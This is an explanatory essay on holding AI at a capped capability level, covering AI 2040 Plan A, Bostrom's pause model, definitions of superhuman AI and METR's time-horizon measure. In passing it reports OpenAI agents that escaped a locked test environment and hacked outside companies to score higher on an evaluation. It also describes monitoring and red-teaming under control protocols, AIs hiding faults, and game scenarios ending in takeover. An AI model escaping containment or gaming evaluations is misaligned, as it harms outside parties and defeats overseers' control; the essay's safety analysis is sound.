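# Can AI be held at a chosen level of capability? Specifying, verifying and maintaining a cap

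## What a capability cap is and who has proposed one

A capability cap, or ceiling, is a level of ability that developers keep their AI systems from exceeding, either by choice or because a law or treaty requires it. Interest in caps comes mainly from worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who doubt that anyone could control such a system have usually proposed slowing development or stopping it. Under a cap, an option between these two, developers would continue up to a chosen level, such as that of the best human experts or slightly above it ("mildly superhuman"). They would then stay at that level for years while people used the existing systems and worked out whether going further was safe.

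### Models, scaffolds and evaluations

Today's leading AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by having it predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and adjusting the weights slightly after each error. They then have it attempt tasks such as programming problems and reinforce whatever worked. Nobody writes the abilities in by hand, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Running the finished model, called inference, normally doesn't change the weights. The model takes a request and produces an answer piece by piece. Inference also uses computing power, and a model often does better on a hard problem when it gets more of it.

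A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With the same weights, a model may fail a programming task when it has one try at the answer but complete it when a scaffold lets it run the code, read the error messages and try again. In an evaluation, someone gives the model a set of tasks under stated conditions and scores the results. The score therefore measures the ability of a particular combination of weights, scaffold and computing time. Anyone who writes a cap has to decide which combinations it covers.

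### Five rules that people confuse

Suppose there were a reliable scale of general ability on which the best human experts score 100. Five quite different rules all go by names like "cap", "pause" or "limit".

| Rule | What it would mean on the imaginary scale |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed ceiling | No system above 110 for as long as the rule lasts |
| Capability band | Systems stay between 100 and 110 |
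| Ceiling on a schedule | No system above 80 in 2031, 90 in 2032, 100 in 2033 |
| Halt to development | No new systems, whatever they would score |
| Ban on single skills | Any general score, but no ability to design a pandemic virus |

A halt is probably the easiest of these to describe, because inspectors need only find out whether anyone is training a new model, not how capable it is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop dangerous advances in capability while keeping today's safe applications available. But a halt to training doesn't quite freeze capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose proposal for a cap is discussed below, argued in a July 2026 interview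 with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that people have barely begun to explore the scaffolds and software they could build on existing models. He would expect two decades of change on the scale of the internet even if all progress on models stopped now.

A band is harder to meet than a ceiling, because a developer can stay under a ceiling by building a weak system, while a band also requires the system to reach a minimum level. Most people who want to hold AI at expert level mean a band even when they mention only a ceiling, since they set the limit that high to get expert-level work from the systems.

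A ban on individual skills is attractive because it leaves a system's other abilities unrestricted. But it doesn't address the worry behind general caps, that a system could be dangerous because it is good at most things.

### Specifying, verifying and maintaining

Any cap requires people to specify the level clearly enough to tell which systems are over it, verify that a given system is not over it, and maintain the cap by keeping systems under that level as methods, hardware and governments change.

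Specifying, verifying and maintaining a cap can each fail separately. For example, two governments might agree by treaty that no AI may be better at software engineering than the best human engineers, and set the limit at solving 90% of a test of 500 programming tasks. Specification fails if the limit doesn't suit its purpose. A system could stay at 85% for years, correctly measured, and still be able to break into almost any computer network, because none of the 500 tasks resembles an attack. Verification fails if the limit is sensible and the system stays under it permanently, but inspectors can't distinguish it from a system that could solve 97% and is holding back. Neither government then has good reason to believe the cap is intact, even though it is. Maintenance fails if the limit and the measurement were both right at the time, but eight months later an engineer writes a better scaffold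 that lets the same weights solve 97%.

### Early versions of the idea

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed something close to a cap, a method of containing an advanced AI that he called "stunting". It meant limiting the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware or with little memory. Bostrom saw that a lightly stunted system might still be clever enough to find a way to make itself smarter, while a heavily stunted one would be of little use. The system's capability would therefore have to fall in a band between the two. However, he was considering how one project might limit one machine, not a level that the whole world would observe.

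In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. OpenAI planned to run this researcher on a very large scale to work out how to align much stronger systems. It aimed to reach human level but did not promise to stay there. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. The team's reasoning, which has outlasted it, was that AI at about human level might be weak enough for people to supervise and still strong enough to do the research that stronger AI would require.

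### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for a cap, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The nonprofit was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. *AI 2040: Plan A* is also a year-by-year scenario, but the nonprofit presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the message is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to prepare.

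In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but is not a listed co-author, describes the sequence. The two governments first agree on joint regulation, track down nearly all AI chips and put them in data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time. Everyone in the world gets access to the results. Around 2035, the countries fix the ceiling at "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI as good as a top human expert at basically every profession. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the world of the scenario would otherwise have reached this level in 2030. Under the plan, AI instead advances slowly over several years before stopping there.

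The plan halts improvement in the quality of the systems, but their number keeps growing, doubling roughly once or twice a year. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at a hundred times human speed. Governments in the scenario eventually slow this growth with a cap-and-trade scheme for computing power and robots, which holds the economy to about one doubling a year, but he doesn't count the scheme among the plan's core principles. A billion very fast experts, taken together, may not be at "expert level" in any sense that matters for safety. Kokotajlo replies that most of the misalignment risk comes from qualitative change. He thinks that running more and bigger models of a familiar kind is only slightly more risky, while letting AIs invent new kinds by themselves could break the methods used to control them. If he is wrong, a ceiling on the quality of each system would leave much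 of the danger in place.

The pause is mainly for alignment research and has several planned stages. At first, AIs from other companies monitor everything the expert-level systems do, because nobody yet assumes those systems are trustworthy. Teams of attackers keep trying to get misbehaviour past the monitors so that defenders can repair the gaps. Kokotajlo believes this can work at human level because a human expert can still judge what the correct behaviour on a task would have been. Alexander says the same controls would not contain a superintelligence.

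With those controls in place, researchers would have time for work that a race discourages, such as cleaning up training data that rewards cheating or redesigning models so that their reasoning is easier to read. Kokotajlo hopes this would produce systems that are "non-robustly" aligned, meaning that they appear honest in every situation people have been able to test, without proof that they would be honest in others. An enormous workforce of these systems would then work on the harder problem of building AI that stays aligned as it becomes more capable, perhaps using new designs that mathematicians can prove things about.

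The ceiling sits where it does because Kokotajlo considers that level weak enough to control with fairly ordinary techniques and strong enough to transform the economy. He says the world could get many of the benefits with few of the risks if it can "hit that sweet spot and stay there". He prefers this to shutting development down, which the scenario calls Plan S, because he thinks a shutdown would probably not last and a hidden project might eventually overtake the rest of the world.

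In the scenario's default course, with no agreement, AI advances from top-expert-dominating AI to superintelligence in only about two months. The joint regime is supposed to make this transition far slower by preventing AI from rapidly automating AI research. Even so, the plan proposes to stop close to the point where AI capabilities would otherwise advance extremely fast.

The end date is less firm than the title suggests, because the cap in effect lasts until alignment is solved. In the scenario, people become confident around 2040 that the AIs are fully aligned and give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments still run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs ask for until 2100 to be really sure, they should have it. In the summary accompanying the interview,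 the pause continues indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The planned length is also a little unclear. Alexander speaks of spending about ten years at the ceiling, but a pause from the mid-2030s to 2040 lasts about five.

80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if governments did adopt it, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He thinks people would probably solve alignment if they had enough time and carried out the plan really well, but overall he expects that they won't solve it in time.

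These figures are judgments, and the closest thing to experimental evidence for them is a series of about 100 role-playing exercises. Around ten of the games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and those went much better on average. But a handful of games run by the plan's own designers is weak evidence of how governments would behave. In roughly two games, players limited the amount of computing for AI development but could not see what it was used for. They kept tightening the limit, which held capability down for several years, but they made little progress on alignment in that time. Then a new American administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over.

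### Bostrom's argument for a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returned to the question from nearly the opposite direction, starting with the harm of delay. About 170,000 people die each day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He counts only the interests of people now alive. If they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 if they survived its launch, then launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

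Of course, the choice is not between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research brings the risk down. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which research shrinks that risk. The best waiting time is then

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

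or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Put another way, one should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a fifth of what remains each year. The formula says to wait until the risk is down to about 10%, which takes a little over seven years. If research removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk each year, the wait is under two years. If it removes only a hundredth, the formula says to launch immediately, since waiting buys too little safety to make up for the deaths. Long delays come out best only when the initial risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow.

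A later version of the model, which also discounts future benefits and allows for some aversion to risk, bears more directly on caps. Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he deliberately leaves undefined) exists, and in the second, developers have it but hold off on deploying it at scale. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the second phase begins, because researchers can then study the real system and get help from it. In the model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for perhaps a year, and then slows for a long time. Bostrom sums up the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years, and it can even be worth hurrying through the first phase to reach the productive start of the second sooner.

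Bostrom and Kokotajlo agree that a pause does the most good when it comes late, with a system of roughly human ability available to study. They disagree about how long it should last. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough, because a capable misaligned AI could hide its faults until it no longer had to, and because several rounds of stopping and retraining would take longer than that in total. Neither has measurements to support his position. Bostrom's burst of rapid progress and Kokotajlo's slower progress are both assumptions, though reasonable ones.

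Bostrom's pause also differs from Plan A's. In Bostrom's model, the new system is not yet in general use, so each month of waiting delays its benefits. In Plan A, the capped systems are in use everywhere during the pause, curing diseases among other things. Bostrom's calculations imply that this difference should matter, because the best pause gets longer if death rates fall sharply before launch, and much longer for people who discount the future only lightly. He doubts that medicine would improve so quickly, given how long clinical trials and worldwide distribution take. Part of the dispute over how long to hold a cap is therefore about how much good expert-level AI could do in its first few years.

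Bostrom's models leave out future generations, and he acknowledges that the risk of extinction becomes a central concern once they are counted. Anyone who gives them much weight will want to wait longer than his tables suggest. He draws no policy recommendation from the models, partly because they ignore some ways a real pause could go wrong. For example, it might come too early and discredit the idea of pausing, or it might become a permanent ban.

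### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, three weeks after Plan A came out, employees of AI companies took up a version of this discussion in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them. A few days later Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead OpenAI's 2023 alignment team, as signatories.

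The signers ask for less than Plan A does. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They are not calling for a slowdown now, and the press accounts mention no level of ability at which development should stop. The signatures do not amount to support for a cap, because someone could sign whether they want a halt, want a ceiling at expert level, or hope the tools are never used.

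The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adjust to new levels of capability. OpenAI's statement on the letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, is just as conditional. The company expects that acceleration may at some point be so high that the world will need to pace it, and offers to help develop the means. Pacing in this sense limits how fast AI improves, which is compatible with a ceiling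 on capability but doesn't require one.

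## Whether "mildly superhuman" names a definite level

The imaginary scale in the previous section gave every system a single score, with the best human experts at 100, but real systems have no such score. Before anyone can say that a real system is slightly better than the best humans, they have to specify which humans, at which tasks, how fast and at what price. They also have to specify whether "the system" means one model, a model with its tools, or a million copies working together. Depending on the answers, the same system can be inside the band or far outside it.

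### Which humans, and at which tasks

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that there is no single "human level" to compare with, because people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work and an AI system will be far ahead of them in some abilities and well behind in others. Researchers have chosen different baselines. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a single well-educated person. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the median human as the baseline for AGI and reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large, well-organised groups of experts at virtually everything.

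Comparisons with people stop distinguishing between systems once they surpass the best human, even though the best human seems the natural baseline for a cap near the top of the human range. Burnell and colleagues would rate a system by the percentage of people it outperforms, but a system slightly better than the best person and one that is vastly better would both score 100%. Defining "mildly superhuman" therefore requires a unit of measurement that still works above the human range.

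The human baseline also rises as people's tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. A cap set "slightly above the best humans" could therefore rise too. People working with this year's permitted AI would outperform people working alone, which would justify a slightly better AI next year. Fixing the baseline at a date solves this, as Genewein and colleagues do when they compare their superintelligence with experts who have only the technology of 2010.

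The range of tasks also matters. An outstanding mathematician is rarely also an outstanding lawyer, and Aguirre notes that no human is at top expert level in everything. A system that equalled the best expert in each field would therefore have a breadth that no person has. Genewein and colleagues remark that a system at expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. So a band that starts at "as good as the best experts at everything" may start within the range of capability that the cap is meant to rule out.

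### Greenblatt's definition of expert-dominating AI

Plan A fixes its ceiling at "top-expert-dominating AI". Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research defines this term fairly precisely in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. The AI must strictly dominate top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The experts may use only AI systems available by January 2023, because otherwise an expert could hand every task to the AI being assessed, and it would be compared with itself.

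Top-expert-dominating AI is one of several capability levels that Greenblatt describes. Greenblatt measures the lower levels by how much AI speeds up the human labour in AI research. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster, and Greenblatt guesses that it would seem about as smart as a fairly junior engineer, with far more knowledge and some glaring weaknesses. A "10x AI" would seem like a median engineer at a leading AI company. Top-expert-dominating AI comes next, followed by "very generally superhuman" AIs, which are qualitatively much more capable than people and greatly outperform them at virtually everything. Greenblatt says that this top level is much less precise and that it is very hard to say much about such systems.

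Mildly superhuman AI would have to fit between the top two levels. That range has a reasonably clear lower limit but hardly any upper limit, and the upper limit is the one a cap needs.

The lower of those two levels doesn't work well as the ceiling either, because its definition requires dominance at virtually everything. A company could comply with a treaty banning such systems and still build an AI that was far better than any scientist but bad at, say, interpreting images. Greenblatt later noted that AI able to automate AI research completely probably comes at a lower level of capability, since top-expert-dominating AI must also have no weaknesses relative to people, including in vision. Without a separate rule on research, this ceiling might allow fully automated AI research, the development that people who want a cap fear most.

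Other writers use the same term without the conditions on speed and cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires that the AI match or exceed the best professionals and be able to learn new skills. Over a long pause, a cost condition makes the level change as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs 80 times as much as an expert would fail Greenblatt's test now and pass it two years later, with the same weights and abilities. Greenblatt had found another problem with using prices. Once AI outperforms the experts, their wages should fall and computing should become more expensive until employers are nearly indifferent between the two, so the test might have to use the prices that would have held without automation.

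Leaving price out also has a drawback, since a system may succeed at a task only when someone spends an absurd amount on computing. One of Greenblatt's readers raised this, and another replied that such spending adds little compared with the improvement from one system to the next. That seems fair while AI is advancing quickly. But under a cap there would be no next system for years, and extra spending would be one of the main ways left to get more out of the existing one.

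### Faster, more numerous or cleverer

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together, across many very general fields, vastly outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

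A cap on how clever each system is restricts only the last of these. A company could still run the permitted system a hundred times faster or make a million copies of it. Genewein and colleagues list what copying adds: each copy starts with the original's complete memory, operators can start and stop copies as needed, and similar copies can share what they learn directly, whereas people have to teach one another in words. These advantages all grow as computing becomes cheaper or more plentiful.

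Bostrom thought the three forms have different "direct reach", meaning each suits different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others. If so, a cap on quality with no limit on speed or numbers could fail, because a large, fast population of expert-level AI researchers could work out how to build something cleverer than themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines an effective population of a hundred thousand such researchers when AI matches the best humans at research, and expects their collective ability to keep growing by many orders of magnitude after that.

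Nobody knows how much a larger population would achieve. The guide observes that a person running ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. A commenter on the guide estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output barely changed. The commenter blamed poor organisation. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and one described how each simple experiment on graphene, a single-layer form of carbon, could be published only once, which left harder ones to do. Both explanations suggest that a million copies would produce much less than a million times the output of one. But if organisation is the obstacle, copies that share memories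 might be held back far less than scientists are.

### Two borderline systems

Whether a system is "mildly superhuman" can depend on how one reads the phrase, as it does for two hypothetical systems. The first proves theorems no mathematician can prove, but it runs a project worse than an ordinary manager and loses track of it after a week. The second only equals the top expert in each field, but the company that owns it runs a million copies at a hundred times human speed.

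| What the phrase limits | The mathematician that can't run a project | A million fast copies of an expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system's strongest ability | Above the band | Inside, at the bottom edge |
| Its average ability | Depends on how much mathematics counts | Inside, at the bottom edge |
| Its weakest ability | Below the band | Inside, at the bottom edge |
| What the whole deployment can do | Above in mathematics, below in management | Probably far above the band |

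The "probably" in the last row comes from the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. Such a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The million copies outnumber those experts, and each does ten years of thinking in about five weeks. If they coordinated well, they would meet the standard on any problem where progress is limited mainly by thinking. They might not meet it where the work has to wait for a cell culture to grow or a factory to open.

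The copies would also meet Greenblatt's conditions, which require the AI to be *at least* twice as fast and set no upper limit on speed or number. Greenblatt expects a top-expert-dominating AI to seem only about as smart as a top expert and to outperform experts through its other advantages.

Treaty drafters could settle the case of the copies by limiting how many may run and how fast, which amounts to a limit on inference computing. The case of the mathematician is harder because every AI system is better at some things than others. Burnell and colleagues describe a system's abilities with a profile across ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, but the profile itself doesn't determine how to combine them into one number.

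### The argument that the target is incoherent

Some critics argue that no system could be mildly superhuman in general, because AI ability is uneven across tasks and the range of human ability is narrow compared with what is possible. On their view, by the time AI is at least as good as experts at everything, it will be wildly superhuman at something.

There is plenty of evidence that AI abilities are uneven. Aguirre reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a set of graduate-level science questions on which human experts average 70%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts such results with a best AI score of 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of puzzles that people found much easier than AI systems did. Later models have scored far higher, but the strong abilities have been improving too, so closing one gap doesn't make the whole profile even. There is also little reason to expect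 an AI's profile to resemble ours. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether human intelligence is general. If it isn't, human performance would be an odd standard for measuring machines.

The second premise does less than it seems to. Say the band runs from a floor *F* to a ceiling *C*, and a system's score on task *i* is *aᵢ*. All its abilities can lie in the band only if

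max *aᵢ* − min *aᵢ* ≤ *C* − *F*

With a floor of 100 and a ceiling of 110, a system's strongest and weakest abilities may differ by at most ten points, so a system more uneven than that cannot fit the band. The vast space above human level leaves room for a system to be very uneven, but doesn't show that it will be. Still, present systems are so uneven that the argument holds in practice for any band worth calling "mild". A phone's calculator is millions of times better than its owner at arithmetic, and nobody would build an expert-level AI system without a calculator.

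The argument doesn't apply to a cap that sets no minimum. A system can stay under 110 at everything if it is allowed to be bad at some things. But with systems as uneven as today's, people can't have one that matches experts at everything without being much better than them at something. They can either keep the cap and accept weaknesses, perhaps in the work they wanted done, or insist on competence everywhere and accept that some abilities will far exceed the cap.

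### How wide the human range is

The width of the human range also matters to a cap because it affects how much warning developers would have before they reached the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the view that the village idiot and Einstein are very close together on the scale of possible minds. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, sets out the usual argument for this view, which is that the brains of the slowest and the sharpest people are nearly identical in design, so the human range must be very narrow. On this argument, AI will cross the range so quickly that it would be superhuman before anyone noticed that it was nearly human.

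Grace calls this only superficially plausible, and evidence from games counts against it. According to AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the course of AI, computers took about 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at chess and over 30 at Go. At classifying images, they took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives evidence that human ability varies widely. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

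Both kinds of evidence are limited. Most of the well-documented machine cases are board games, which may be unusual. AI Impacts also warns against inferring much from differences between people, because harmful mutations arise in every generation and would make people differ in ability regardless of how hard it is to improve on the human brain. The apparent width of the human range also depends on the task. In *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, one commenter suspected that the gaps between people look much larger in writing fiction or programming than in tasks animals also do, such as navigating a maze.

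Part of the disagreement comes from measuring two different things. The human range can take many years of engineering to cross and still be narrow compared with the range above it. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the time AI would need to get from the village idiot to Einstein, but he has not withdrawn his claim about how much room there is above Einstein. AI Impacts does not address that second question. *How Smart Are Humans?* gives the common argument for a lot of room: people can build computers and animals can't, so intelligence varies enormously, and it would be surprising if humans were at the top. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports finding no principled argument that AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable humans.

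For a cap at expert level, the time AI takes to cross the top of the human range matters more than the time it takes to cross the whole range. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that Go programs took twenty years to progress from losing to children, even with a large head start, to beating everyone. They needed only six months of that time to get from never having won a fair game against a professional to defeating one of the world's greatest players. The quiz-show program Watson took perhaps two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best players.

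Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, estimates in *My AI Opinions* how long a "superhuman gap" will last. The gap opens when AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs and closes when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than a year, 50% that it lasts less than four, and 75% that it lasts less than ten. These are guesses, but a band just slightly above the best experts would occupy only the last part of the gap. Without a deliberate slowdown, AI might pass through that band in a few months.

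### Redrawing the line

Since no single level fits an uneven system, the obvious fix is to set a separate limit for each ability, such as mathematics, hacking or persuasion. The mathematician above would then be over one limit and under the rest, and nobody would have to decide its overall level. Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties could be a first draft of the list of abilities.

But replacing one general level with the list loses some protection. AI memory and arithmetic already far exceed any human ceiling, so they would need exemptions, and an exempt ability can stand in for a capped one. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by searching enormous numbers of positions, so a ceiling on its intuitive judgement of a position would not have stopped it. Burnell and colleagues also think it certain that AI will develop abilities that don't fit their scheme,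 and a list can't limit abilities its drafters haven't thought of. Finally, separate ceilings don't limit combinations of abilities. Aguirre suggests picturing full AGI as the ten most capable people you know of combined into one, who never tires and works for less than the minimum wage, and such a system could stay under every ceiling on the list.

Another way to repair the definition is to consider only the abilities that would let an AI take power. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes the threshold of "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The relevant skills are those of leading chief executives, generals and statesmen, including predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and pursuing plans over years while gathering resources. The essay argues that an AI is no safer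 for being unable to solve a Rubik's cube with its own robot hand, because it could pay someone to do it.

This reading aims directly at the danger. It puts the mathematician that can't run a project well under the line, while the million copies may be over it even though no single copy is. However, the essay concedes that this threshold is as vague as the ones it would replace. It also depends on circumstances. The same agent might be harmless on a laptop and strategically superhuman with ten billion dollars to spend, so an inspector who examined only the model could not tell which it was. A reader added that if people have capable AI advisers, the best human groups improve too, and the line might never be crossed however powerful AI became. The proposal also leaves AI research outside the limit. The essay considers it possible in principle, though not plausible, that AI could improve itself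 very quickly without becoming good at strategy, and the cap would permit this until the strategic skill appeared.

Aguirre defines AGI by high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and proposes forbidding systems that have all three at or above the level of top humans. Systems with any two would remain legal, with more safeguards than systems with only one. A company could build a brilliant general adviser that takes no actions, or a superhuman specialist that acts on its own in a narrow field. *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of his essay, would also allow several limited parts to work together as a highly capable whole if people could monitor and control it. This deals with lopsided systems better than a single level does, because it sets no limit on a system's mathematical ability as long as the system lacks the autonomy to run things.

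Aguirre's rule would prevent most of what Plan A's pause is meant to achieve. An expert-level AI that works unsupervised at any profession has all three properties, so the rule would forbid the systems that Plan A would use to do alignment research and run much of the economy. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback, but he thinks human scientists with good tools should try first.

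His rule also replaces one vague quantity with three, and autonomy may be the hardest to define because it depends partly on software that anyone can add. A company might sell a general adviser that only answers questions, and a customer might write a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. The customer would be running something the rule forbids, even though nobody had changed the model.

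## Scales on which a ceiling could be written

To enforce a ceiling, inspectors must be able to tell which systems exceed it. The two best-developed candidate scales are METR's time horizon, which expresses ability in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one number. Some definitions of AGI also include a scoring scheme. Researchers made all of these to track progress, and they would have to meet a higher standard to be used for a legal limit.

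### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it measures how difficult the tasks are, and AI systems usually complete tasks within their ability several times faster than people do. People often mistake the time horizon for how long an AI can work unattended.

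METR starts with tasks that a program can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times contractors, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. Typically about four people try each task, and its official length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

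The AI system then attempts each task six times, working in a scaffold. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

ln[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

A more capable system has a higher *α*, and *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. If *α* is 4.2 and *β* is 0.6, with time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At *p* = 80%, the same system's horizon is only about 26 minutes. A treaty would therefore have to name a success rate as well as a number of hours.

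A ceiling written as a time horizon would also have to name a kind of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen. Real jobs may differ even more from the test tasks, which are self-contained and clearly specified. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain, because Naam had to estimate the benchmark side from the Epoch index and some of the tasks that staff give to an AI may be impossible for anyone. Still, a forty-hour horizon on a software test clearly doesn't mean that an AI can do forty hours of anybody's job.

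METR puts the error in its estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. It sees little sense in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a system measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

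A treaty could avoid part of this problem by adopting a fixed set of tasks with official times. If all the official times were too long by the same factor, every system's score would be too high by that factor, and the systems would still rank in the same order. The limit would be set in "treaty hours", and it would matter less whether these were true hours.

### The November 2026 update

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks long enough to measure newer AI systems. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore added tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot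 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, although models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. Before the update, METR's plot showed time horizons doubling about every four months, whereas the original paper estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The update also includes work that a program can't score. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these are hard to convert into hours of human work.

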